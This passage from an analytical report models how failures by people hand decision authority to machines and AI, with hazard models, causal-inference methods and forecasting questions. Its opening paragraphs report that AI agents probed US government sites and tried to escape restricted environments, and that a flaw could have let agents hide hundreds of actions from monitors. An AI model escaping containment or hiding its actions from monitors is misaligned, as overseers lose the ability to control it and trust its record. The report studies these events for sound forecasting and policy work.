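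Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company promised to resume training when it had additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

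The models returned with a smaller scope, because OpenAI now trains them without live internet access. Meanwhile, an automated monitoring system gained authority. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, the system alerted staff, who had to pause the work unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. By November the system paused the work automatically if a model reached the internet. A machine's failure can therefore transfer authority from people to a different machine, as a person's failure can.

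The conditions for resuming may limit OpenAI's work more than the pause did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring introduced in August increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that work, while the eleven-day pause took up 3% of a year. A short halt is easy to reverse, so the conditions for resuming are a better measure of how much authority the company has withdrawn.

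### What makes reversal harder or easier

Lost staff are probably the most serious practical obstacle. Suppose a machine's errors cost a prison service *h* a year, and having people do the work instead would cost an extra *w* a year. Rebuilding the old office costs *R* once. Going back pays for itself within *T* years if

(*h* − *w*)*T* > *R*.

If *h* is £3 million and *w* is £2 million, the service gains £1 million a year by going back. While the experienced clerks still work in the building, *R* might be £1 million, which the service would recover in a year. Once they have left and the service has to recruit and train others, *R* might be £4 million. Recovering that would take four years, which is longer than many ministers stay in one post. OpenAI could resume or stop within days because it kept its researchers throughout.

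The inequality leaves out money already spent on the machine, since the service cannot recover it either way, but that money still affects decisions. Maryland owed money on its touchscreens. Officials who admit that an expensive system has failed are also admitting that they chose it. A change of government can make reversal easier, because new ministers can blame the old ones for the purchase.

A machine is harder to remove when the law requires that particular machine. A railroad cannot switch off PTC without permission, even if its managers think it a waste of money. The Help America Vote Act, however, let states choose paper ballots with an accessible marking device, so they could abandon paperless machines without a repeal by Congress. The law can also force a reversal where politics has failed to, as it did with Robodebt. But a change in the law can have no effect until somebody compares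 it with the software, as happened with the jobseekers' payments.

Reversal is easier when the victims are visible, though they may also need to be numerous, organised or able to go to court. The Dutch government fell over a similar scandal with childcare benefits, and Moynihan argues that politicians underestimate the political risks of automation failure. Welfare claimants often cannot afford lawyers, and each sees only their own wrong letter, whereas a candidate who loses an election by 369 votes has lawyers, a party and an immediate reason to demand the ballots.

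## Whether the failure caused the change or only set its date

The claim's fourth premise is that authority moves to a machine sooner than it would have without the failure. A machine installed three months after a scandal does not prove this, because the government may have been about to install it anyway.

### Three effects with the same visible history

Suppose a prison frees the wrong man in 2026 and the prison service installs its checking program later that year. The failure could have had any of three effects:

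| Effect of the failure | Installation date | Date without the failure | Extra years of machine authority by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It created the transfer | 2026 | Never | 14 |
| It brought the transfer forward | 2026 | 2031 | 5 |
| It only gave the transfer a public justification | 2026 | 2026 | 0 |

Official records contain only the installation date, which is the same in every row, so a researcher has to estimate when the system would have been installed without the failure.

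Documents from before the failure can help distinguish the two cases. If the service had already signed a contract for delivery in 2026, the mistaken release only made the transfer easier for the minister to justify in public. An unfinished bill or a budget request suggests that the failure brought the transfer forward, as at Chatsworth, where both chambers had already passed versions of the law. Repeated refusals to buy the program are the best evidence that the failure caused the transfer. Even then, a service that refused in 2018 and 2022 might have agreed in 2034, once the price had fallen. Saying that it would never have bought the program therefore means, in practice, that it would not have done so for as long as anyone can reasonably predict.

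A failure can also delay automation. Managers who spend a year on an inquiry and retraining may postpone a program they had planned to install. Researchers who look only for cases where a failure sped up automation will miss these delays.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember some accidents because a law followed. Accidents that changed nothing are harder to find, so a list of well-known cases exaggerates how often failures lead people to hand authority to machines. The invented counts below show how large this selection bias can be.

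| Group | Number | Machine gained authority within two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All comparable failures, including the famous ones | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Similar organisations with no failure | 200 | 14 | 7% |

Adding the forgotten failures cuts the apparent success rate from 80% to 12%. The organisations with no failure show how often the change happens anyway. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the failures account for only five of those 12 percentage points, or about 10 of the 24 transfers. Some of those 10 organisations might have installed the machine a few years later even without a failure.

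American railways provide a rough count from real cases. NTSB's *Testimony Before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation United States Senate* (2019) reported that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented more than 150 of the accidents the agency had investigated since 1969, and almost 300 deaths. Four of the accidents already described, at Chase, Chatsworth, the Bronx and Philadelphia, led within a year to a law or order that gave a machine more authority. Even if a full search found three times as many, about 8% of the preventable accidents would have had that result.

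That percentage may understate the effect of accidents, because several accidents together can build pressure. The 1969 collision at Darien led only to a recommendation, but it was still in place when Congress wrote its law in 2008. The count also includes accidents that happened after Congress had decided. A fair analysis would therefore look at series of accidents as well as single ones.

### How often investigators and disasters get results

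The NTSB's overall record looks much better. The NTSB reports more than 14,900 recommendations in its first 52 years, with favourable action on over 80% of them. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, cites a similar rate for 1967 to 1995. But few recommendations would give a machine power over people. Among 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019, Roggow found that the most common kind dealt with company, management, staffing or regulatory issues.

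The success rate also depends on how unresolved recommendations are counted. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard that year, 36 of them (84%) after acceptable action. Another 197 remained open at year's end with responses the board considered unacceptable. A rate based on closed cases leaves these out, though many date from earlier years and so don't belong in the same percentage.

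Delays have the same problem. News21's *Travel Safety Recommendations Ignored for Years*, an investigation by student journalists and the Center for Public Integrity, found that the average time to carry out a recommendation rose from just over three years to 5.4 between 2000 and 2010. Aviation took nearly four years and highway agencies almost eight. The averages omit the quarter of recommendations that were still pending or that the board had replaced or given up on. If that quarter eventually took 15 years each, the overall average would be

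0.75 × 5.4 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.8 years.

Anti-lock brakes, which override a driver's foot, took much longer: regulators required them on trucks 24 years after the NTSB recommended them.

Even an expensive machine can be in place sooner than a management system prompted by the same crash. The 2008 law that required PTC also told regulators to make railroads adopt programs for finding and reducing safety risks. The regulator published its rule for passenger railroads in 2016, then kept postponing it. By June 2019, when it proposed a seventh delay, railroads had PTC working on much of their track.

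Studies of natural disasters give less reason to expect reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' progress on disaster policy between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. About 74% of all the countries reported improvement, so a researcher who studied one country after a bad earthquake would probably have found that policy had improved and might have credited the earthquake.

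The governments graded their own progress, and the study followed them for only a few years and covered general preparedness, not machines. It is still a useful warning about case studies, because most of these countries improved whether or not they had suffered unusually bad disasters.

### How to build a fair sample

To test the claim properly, a researcher would list the failures before looking at what followed. For mistaken prison releases, the list might include every case that at least three national newspapers covered in its first week. It would need fixed start and end dates and would have to include cases in which officials only suspended someone.

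The next step is to code every response on the authority scale:

1. Record the machine's level and scope on the day before the failure.
2. Record them again after two, five and ten years, since laws can take a decade to have an effect.
3. Code formal and working authority separately, using the rules for one and logs or interviews for the other.
4. Record responses without a machine, such as discipline or hiring, and code an unchanged machine as no change.
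5. Note whether a finished product existed before the failure.

The coders should not know which cases followed a scandal, or they may see larger changes where they expect them. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, took this precaution when they hired eight people to classify 3,199 American gun laws from short summaries. The coders chose among five categories, such as "tightening" and "loosening", and two coders agreed 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The authority scale also has five categories, and news reports about software are often vaguer than summaries of laws, so its coders would need the contracts and operating rules.

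### Looking for a break in the trend

An interrupted time series follows one organisation before and after an event and checks whether the trend changes. Suppose *y* is the percentage of sentence calculations in which staff accept the software's date without checking it. Before a failure in month *T*, the trend is

*y* = *a* + *bt*,

where *t* is the month and *b* the usual monthly increase. Afterwards it becomes

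*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*),

where *c* is an immediate jump and *d* a change in the monthly increase.

If the share normally rises by one point a month (*b*), jumps six points after a scandal (*c*) and then continues at its old pace, the failure brought the change forward by *c* ÷ *b*, or six months. If the share had been flat for years before the jump, the old trend would never have reached the new level, which suggests that the failure caused the transfer. If the share neither jumps nor changes pace (*c* and *d* are both zero), the failure changed at most the reasons officials gave.

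This method needs monthly records from well before the failure, and no other major change at about the same time. English prisons would be a difficult case because an early-release scheme, new court checks and new software all arrived within about two years, and any of them could cause a break in the trend. The method also suits gradual changes in working authority better than a law like the PTC mandate, which changes formal authority once.

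### Comparing places with and without a failure

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing similar jurisdictions, of which only some had a failure. The usual estimate, called difference-in-differences, is

effect = (change where the failure happened) − (change elsewhere).

Suppose the share of prison services using a blocking program rises from 10% to 40% among those that had a scandal, and from 10% to 25% among those that did not. The estimated effect of a scandal is 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points. If the services without a scandal also reach 40% three years later, the scandals only made the transfer of authority happen sooner. If they stay at 25% for decades, the scandals probably caused transfers that would not otherwise have happened.

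The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the scandals. It also assumes that a scandal in one place doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful when the places share newspapers and suppliers.

Luca and colleagues used this approach on mass shootings and state gun laws from 1989 to 2014. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a state the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. It had no significant effect on the number of enacted laws that tightened gun restrictions, but the number that loosened them roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature. The shootings got legislators to act, and the party in power influenced the direction of the laws. By analogy, a clerk's mistake may lead to automation mainly where the government already favors it, and to more clerks elsewhere.

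Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, studied a kind of public failure closer to a prison's mistaken release. She searched the archives of 108 local newspapers for child deaths that raised questions about American child protection agencies, and found 60 periods of unusually heavy coverage. She compared the affected jurisdictions with others that had not recently had such a case. Over the next two years, the rate of first-time removals of young children from their homes was 19% higher than expected. Less publicised deaths had no detectable effect.

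This is strong evidence that publicity can change official decisions. But the increase came mainly from investigators, who more often found maltreatment and removed the child. A highly visible human failure therefore had a large effect without a machine. An earlier study, *Media coverage of agency-related child maltreatment fatalities*, linked heavy coverage to new state laws on child welfare. Counting only laws or only machines would miss much of the response.

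This method would suit American state prisons, because there are fifty systems and each can buy its own software, but not air traffic control, which the FAA runs nationally. The method also cannot detect a response that affects every state at once. Luca and colleagues point out that their estimates exclude national reactions to a shooting, and a similar study of railways would have missed the PTC law.

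### How AI gains authority without a disaster

Governments have recently given AI a role in many decisions without a public failure to prompt them. The US government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 active or planned uses of AI. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a 2024 count of 2,133, which makes the increase about 70%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count of 1,757.

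Some of the growth in disclosed government AI use comes from better reporting. NASA disclosed more of its research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and clearer instructions probably led other agencies to list more. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

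Most entries also reveal little about authority, since a translation tool and a system that helps decide who gets a benefit each count as one use. A better measure is the number of "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. There were 445 of these, compared with 351 in 2024, when a broader definition also included AI that "significantly influenced" outcomes. The reported number therefore grew by about 27%, even under a narrower definition, although *AI Use by the US Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) notes that agencies apply the label inconsistently.

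Martorana (2025), writing in *AI in Action* as the government's chief information officer, reported that agencies gave efficiency and carrying out their missions as the main reasons for the previous year's growth in AI use. Scandals could still have prompted individual tools, such as the system the Bureau of Prisons is developing to predict misconduct by new inmates, but the inventory's short descriptions rarely include an agency's reasons for wanting a tool. Still, one country's civil service added dozens of high-impact uses in a year, and it seems unlikely that more than a few followed a famous mistake.

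Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, introduced AI mainly to save money. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required doctors in six states to get approval before providing more than a dozen treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to review the requests. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials hope to contain costs and reduce fraud. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that officials cited an estimate of up to $5.8 billion spent in 2022 on services with minimal benefit.

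The transfer of authority is substantial even though a general suspicion of doctors is not a visible human failure. Doctors could previously provide most of these treatments without asking anyone. A clinician must review every denial, so the AI is formally at level 2 for denials. The rules don't guarantee the same review for approvals, so the AI could have more authority there.

The companies also have an incentive to refuse requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that their pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, although they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Within three months, the government had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials.

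The pilot also shows how well a comparison between jurisdictions can work. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% relative to the other states. Untargeted services showed no significant change, so a general fall in medical care is an unlikely explanation. However, the government had chosen states with high use of the targeted services, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

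In May 2026 New Zealand's government announced that it would cut about 8,500 public sector jobs and replace many of them with AI and automation. *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?* (Sinclair, 2026) reports that finance minister Nicola Willis expected to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years, or about NZ$70,000 per job per year. The announcement is evidence of a motive for transferring authority more than of a transfer, since how much authority moves will depend on which decisions the new systems make.

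A government could also schedule a transfer in advance. For example, a health service could let a program renew prescriptions for skin creams. A doctor would approve each of the first 200 renewals (level 2). After that, doctors would check only a monthly sample, once patients already had their medicine. The program would then be close to level 5, though within a very narrow scope. The schedule depends on the number of renewals, so the program's authority could rise without any doctor making a mistake.

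### Whether cost and staffing explain more

Cost and ordinary efficiency probably explain much more of AI's growing authority than visible failures do, if that growth is measured by the number of new uses. They operate every year, while scandals happen only occasionally. They can also give a system a high level of authority, as they did with Robodebt.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A minister may present a purchase as a saving when a scandal made it possible, or as a safety measure when the aim is to cut staff. Staff shortages can also have opposite effects. A shortage of clerks makes software more attractive, but Brookings found that a shortage of technical staff slows its adoption, and that recent federal job cuts may have removed some newly hired AI specialists.

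Cost and failure may also work together. Government technologists told Brookings that White House directives gave them cover to experiment. A public mistake could give managers similar cover to buy a program they already wanted for its savings. Suppose 5% of prison services adopt a program when they have neither a scandal nor a budget problem, 8% after a scandal alone, 20% under budget pressure alone and 35% with both. A scandal then raises adoption by three percentage points among well-funded services and by fifteen among those short of money. The effect of each cause would depend on the other, so researchers should record vacancies, budgets and expected savings alongside each failure.

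PTC is the hardest case to explain by cost, because Congress required it even though its expected costs far exceeded its safety benefits. A machine that saves money will probably be adopted eventually, so a failure can do little more than change the date, but one that loses money may never be adopted unless an accident makes it politically difficult to refuse. If so, failures should create transfers mostly in safety equipment, while in benefit offices they should mainly bring forward or justify programs that managers wanted for their savings.

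## How to forecast sudden jumps in AI authority

A checking program may only make recommendations for ten years, then gain the power to block prison releases in a single month. A trend line through those ten years is flat, so extending it would predict no change. Averaging over many organisations also hides jumps. If five out of 100 prison services move from level 2 to level 4 every year, the average rises smoothly by 0.1 of a level a year, although no service is ever at level 2.1. A trend that forecasts the group's average well can therefore be a bad forecast for each service.

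A detailed story about one disaster can make a handover of authority to AI seem more likely than it is. Each step in a story about a scandal, a furious minister and a contractor with a finished product may follow naturally from the last, but every added detail makes the whole story less probable. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that even the most likely single scenario will probably not happen as described. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

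With a hazard model, forecasters can allow for sudden jumps without assuming that any particular disaster will cause one. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet.

### A hazard model in steps

All the rates and probabilities in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose that visible human failures occur in a prison service at random, at an average rate λ = 0.5 a year. The chance that any one of them transfers authority to a machine is

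*p* = attention × human blame × readiness × political success
= 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.096.

Each factor is conditional on those before it. The 0.4, for example, is the chance that a machine is ready, given that a failure has drawn attention and people have blamed a person for it. Failures that lead to a transfer therefore occur at a rate of λ*p* = 0.048 a year.

Organisations also automate to save money or because a contract has come up for renewal. Suppose this background hazard is 0.05 a year, a figure that a real forecaster would take from similar organisations that had no failure. The total hazard *h* is then 0.098 a year. The chance that nothing happens in a short time d*t* is 1 − *h* d*t*, and multiplying these chances over *T* years gives exp(−*hT*). The chance of a transfer within five years is

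1 − exp(−(0.05 + 0.048) × 5) ≈ 39%.

Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption | Hazard per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No human failures | 0.05 | 22% |
| Failures, with readiness at 0.4 | 0.098 | 39% |
| Readiness doubled to 0.8 | 0.146 | 52% |
| Readiness and the background hazard both doubled | 0.196 | 62% |
| Readiness at 0.4, and a two-year lag before use | 0.098, for three years | 25% |

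The service has a 92% chance of at least one visible failure in five years, but each failure has less than a one in ten chance of prompting a transfer of authority to a machine. A forecast that the next failure will lead to a transfer will therefore usually be wrong. Even so, failures cut the average wait for a transfer from 20 years to about ten. When a transfer does happen, there is a 49% chance (0.048 ÷ 0.098) that a failure prompted it.

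Readiness probably raises the background hazard too, since a finished product appeals to managers who only want to save money, so the 52% in the table may understate the effect of a better product. Readiness also changes over time. If it rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over the five years, the total hazard roughly doubles from 0.074 to 0.146, and the chance of a transfer is about 42%. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would expect too many transfers early and too few late.

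If a machine takes two years to enter use after the decision to give it authority, only decisions in the first three years of a five-year forecast can lead to use within the period. Lags have ranged from almost nothing for the rule that pilots follow TCAS to twelve years for positive train control, so the forecast should give separate probabilities for the decision and for the machine's use.

### Adding reversals

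Suppose services without a powerful machine introduce one at a rate μ, and services that have one take its authority away at a rate ρ. In the long run the two flows balance. If *s* is the share of time under machine authority, then μ(1 − *s*) = ρ*s*, which gives

*s* = μ ÷ (μ + ρ).

With μ = 0.098 and ρ = 0.05, the machine has authority 66% of the time in the long run. Without human failures, μ falls to 0.05 and the share to 50%. If reversals are much rarer, with ρ = 0.01, the share is 91% with human failures and 83% without them. Human failures then mainly affect when authority transfers, and have less effect on the long-run share because most services end up with the machine either way.

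The probability that an AI system has authority over a service can take years to approach its long-run level. A service that starts without AI authority has a 35% chance of being under it after five years. The chance that a transfer has happened at some point in those five years is slightly higher, at 39%, because some transfers will already have ended.

The formula has only two states, while organisations that withdraw authority from a machine often keep it in a lesser role. A table of yearly probabilities can represent this. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose one for types of AI incident. In their hypothetical example, a rare type has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. The same method works for authority, again with invented numbers:

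| Position this year | No machine next year | Machine recommends (level 2) next year | Machine overrides (level 4) next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Level 2 | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Level 4 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

In the long run, this service has no machine 9% of the time, a level 2 machine 55% of the time and a level 4 machine 36% of the time. Level 4 machines lose their authority fairly often, but they drop to level 2 instead of disappearing, as in the ratchet that Higgs described.

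### When failures come in clusters

The model so far assumes that a failure today has no effect on the chance of another next month. A Hawkes process drops this assumption. Each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

λ(*t*) = λ₀ + the sum over past failures of *k* exp(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where λ₀ is the baseline rate, *tᵢ* is the date of each past failure, *k* is the jump in the rate after it and β is how quickly the effect fades. Take λ₀ = 0.3, *k* = 0.8 and β = 2. An isolated failure raises the rate from 0.3 to 1.1 a year, and six months later the rate has fallen to about 0.6. Each failure directly sets off an average of *k* ÷ β = 0.4 more, so the long-run rate is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 a year, the same as in the simple model.

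If every failure has the same chance *p* of leading to a transfer, clustering only lowers the five-year probability from 39% to about 38%. Clustering matters more if the public and politicians react more strongly to repeated failures, which look like a pattern. If *p* is 0.096 for the first failure in a cluster and 0.3 for those that follow, the five-year probability rises to about 45%.

Some evidence from software suggests that errors cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied 163 sessions in which AI agents wrote code. They fitted models to some sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. Models that took earlier errors into account better predicted when errors would happen. The improvement was equivalent to giving each of the 52 errors about 21% more probability. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and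 errors minutes apart in a coding session may have little in common with scandals months apart in a prison service.

Clusters of failures can also mislead forecasters. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) tested whether one alert about a network attack made another more likely. A Hawkes model, which assumes such an effect, fitted best in a 1% sample. In the full data, the apparent effect shrank substantially, and the alerts seemed more consistent with a rate that rose and fell smoothly. Likewise, overcrowding and confusing release rules could cause several prison errors in one autumn without any error causing another. Journalists also look harder for mistakes after a scandal, so reported failures may jump even if actual failures do not.

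### Size, scope and shared suppliers

A forecast of whether authority will move should also cover how far it will move and over how many decisions. Suppose 70% of transfers cover one prison with 500 releases a year, 25% cover a region with 10,000, and 5% cover a whole country with 57,000. The typical transfer then affects 500 releases, but the average is

0.70 × 500 + 0.25 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 57,000 = 5,700.

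Half of that average comes from the 5% of transfers that are national. A forecast that covers only the typical case therefore leaves out much of what matters, as it would for public budgets, which also have fat tails. The level of authority needs a separate forecast, because a program that advises on 57,000 releases may determine fewer outcomes than one that can block 10,000.

Organisations that use the same AI supplier can also gain or lose AI systems at the same time. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) gives the example of a May 2026 security incident at Canvas, a learning system that thousands of schools and universities use. GO-Science, the British government's science office, expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030 (*AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026), so such shared weaknesses may become common.

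The effect is easy to miss in separate forecasts. Suppose ten public services each have a 5% chance of withdrawing their AI system in a given year. If they act independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one withdraws and practically no chance that all ten do. Now suppose they share a supplier that has a 4% chance of a failure serious enough to make all ten withdraw, and each also has a 1% chance of withdrawing for its own reasons. Each service's chance of withdrawing is still about 5%, but the chance that at least one withdraws falls to 13%, and the chance that all ten do rises to 4%.

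Shared suppliers can also speed up transfers. Once one ministry has tested a product and negotiated a contract, other ministries can adopt the product more easily, and a scandal in any of them can trigger adoption. Using different suppliers reduces the risk that the same technical fault affects several ministries, though one algorithm's failure may still damage public trust in the others.

### Writing a question that can be settled

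Forecasters need questions whose answers everyone will later agree on, and the wording of those questions determines which events count. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though someone interested in government power over AI might have called it a clear example of that power.

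A question about "AI taking over prison releases" would cause worse disputes. It is better to split it into three:

| Subject | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | By 31 December 2029, will a minister say publicly that a program will be able to block releases? | An official statement |
| Formal authority | On that date, will rules in force in at least half of all prisons forbid staff to free anyone whom the program has blocked? | The rules or the contract |
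| Working authority | In the last three months of 2029, will staff free fewer than 5% of the people the program blocks without first resolving the mismatch? | Logs, or an audit of at least 200 blocked releases |

A forecaster might reasonably answer 50%, 20% and 30%. Working authority can be more likely than formal authority, because staff may always obey a warning that the rules let them ignore. For a program that only calculates release dates, the third question could be whether staff accept at least 90% of its dates without checking them. The question should also specify how it will be settled if the prison service refuses to publish its logs. Otherwise the people settling it may rely on the announcement, which is the easiest of the three to verify.

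Small changes in wording can move answers to a forecasting question by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The reviewers also argue that prediction markets probably give earlier dates than surveys partly because a market needs a narrow, checkable target, which is easier to reach.

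Forecasters can estimate the effect of a failure by comparing the chance of a transfer within two years if a mistaken release leads the national news for a week with the chance if none does. The difference doesn't isolate the scandal's effect, because a service with notorious mistakes may also have older records and fewer staff.

### What to watch, and how to update

Each part of the model has its own indicators:

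| Part of the model | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Near misses, error counts, vacancies and caseloads |
| Attention | How long national news outlets lead with the story, and whether a second failure follows |
| Human blame | Whether early official statements name an employee, the equipment or the budget |
| Readiness | Trials, tenders and use of the same product elsewhere |
| Political success | Draft laws, budget requests and the position of unions |
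| Lag | How many sites lack the equipment, and how many organisations have to agree |
| Working authority | How often staff overrule the machine, and how long they spend on each case |
| Reversal | Court cases, the machine's own errors, and whether experienced staff remain |

Working authority needs the closest attention because official documents rarely record it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a reviewer can control a system only if they have enough information, competence and time, and can refuse in practice. It adds that a system's technical access may exceed its official permission. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to AI systems that draw up the options a manager chooses from. A useful check is therefore whether staff ever choose an option the AI did not list.

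Sarma and colleagues advise against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown difficult tests without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. Similarly, a product trial in one prison should raise the estimate of readiness but should not decide the forecast on its own.

After a failure, the forecaster can replace each factor with what has happened. At first, the chance that this particular failure will transfer authority is 9.6%. If it leads the news for a week, the attention factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 12%. If officials and the press then blame the clerk, it rises to 20%, and if a finished product is also available, to 50%. If people blame the locks instead, this failure is no longer expected to transfer authority, and the forecast returns to the background hazard plus the chance of future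 failures.

The long-term rates should move less. A forecaster can treat the original λ of 0.5 as if it came from two failures in four years. A year with two more failures raises it to four in five years, or 0.8, while a year with none lowers it to two in five, or 0.4. The forecaster can treat *p* as roughly one transfer in ten failures. If the next failure leads to a transfer, the estimate rises to two in eleven, or 18%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to one in eleven, or 9%.

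### What published methods leave out

Most published AI forecasts predict what AI will be able to do, not what people will allow it to decide. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and it changes society. Most of the methods they review forecast capability, and they found no validated model linking capability to social change. Even deployment is a poor measure of how much people allow AI to decide.

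The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, does include political decisions, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. But the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't estimate how likely such decisions are.

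The expert panel's survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covered AI's effect on society as well as its abilities. The panel's later survey on risks gives a rough input for the reversal rate. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it will have happened by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 31% chance by 2035, or about 4% a year. A forecaster would still have to estimate how often such failures lead anyone to withdraw an AI system.

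GO-Science comes closer to treating authority as a separate question. One of the six uncertainties in its scenarios is adoption, which includes how much autonomy people grant to AI. Two of its five scenarios for 2030 assume similar AI abilities but very different authority. In "Augmented Growth" people remain involved in most tasks, while in "Transformation Economy" AI pushes them out of most. But the adoption scale combines how widely people use AI with how much freedom they give it, and a country could use AI widely while giving it little freedom, or the reverse. GO-Science also deliberately leaves out likelihoods and any response by the British government, which a forecast of political transfers needs most.

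Mengesha and colleagues go further and reject ranking crises by likelihood. They build a library of scenarios from combinations of yes-or-no features, then ask which powers and skills a government would need in each. In scenarios about cyberattacks and concentrated power, one feature is whether an AI acts alone or needs a person's approval. Each of these scenarios therefore fixes the AI's authority in advance, and the method does not estimate how that authority might change. Their pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and the method does not specify when to act. A prison service could use it to decide to keep enough trained clerks to run the office by hand, which is sensible at almost any probability, but not to estimate whether a blocking program is likely next year.

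Some mathematical models do treat authority as something that changes, though only within one organisation. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives an AI's recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1:

final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × trusted alternative.

If an AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the trusted method recommends 40%, and the AI's recommendation has a weight (α) of 0.25, the fund puts in 50%. The organisation raises or lowers α as evidence about the AI accumulates. This suits decisions about amounts, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to release a prisoner. In Yan and colleagues' model, a supervisor instead switches between human and AI control, in either direction. In their simulations, human control gave the best quality at the highest cost, and AI control gave the worst quality at the lowest cost. Both models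 cover how much authority a sensible manager should delegate, but neither includes the pressure on ministers to respond to news coverage.

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) uses a Hawkes process to model how AI patent publications and public reactions influence each other. Patents are a poor measure of authority, because an inventor can patent a system that nobody ever allows to make decisions. A similar model could instead link human errors, news coverage and new powers for machines.

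Most research on AI crises concerns the opposite direction, in which a machine's failure leads people to restrict AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis could lead to international coordination, and suggest that resistance to change may collapse once the damage is visible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more sceptical. In its model of a race between AI developers, a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a higher estimate of that harm doesn't affect their decisions about whether to hurry. Unless governments also changed the incentives, for instance through liability rules, a limited disaster would then do little to slow the race, and could speed it up under some beliefs about rivals. A forecaster should therefore not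 assume that every AI failure raises the reversal rate.

### How far to trust the numbers

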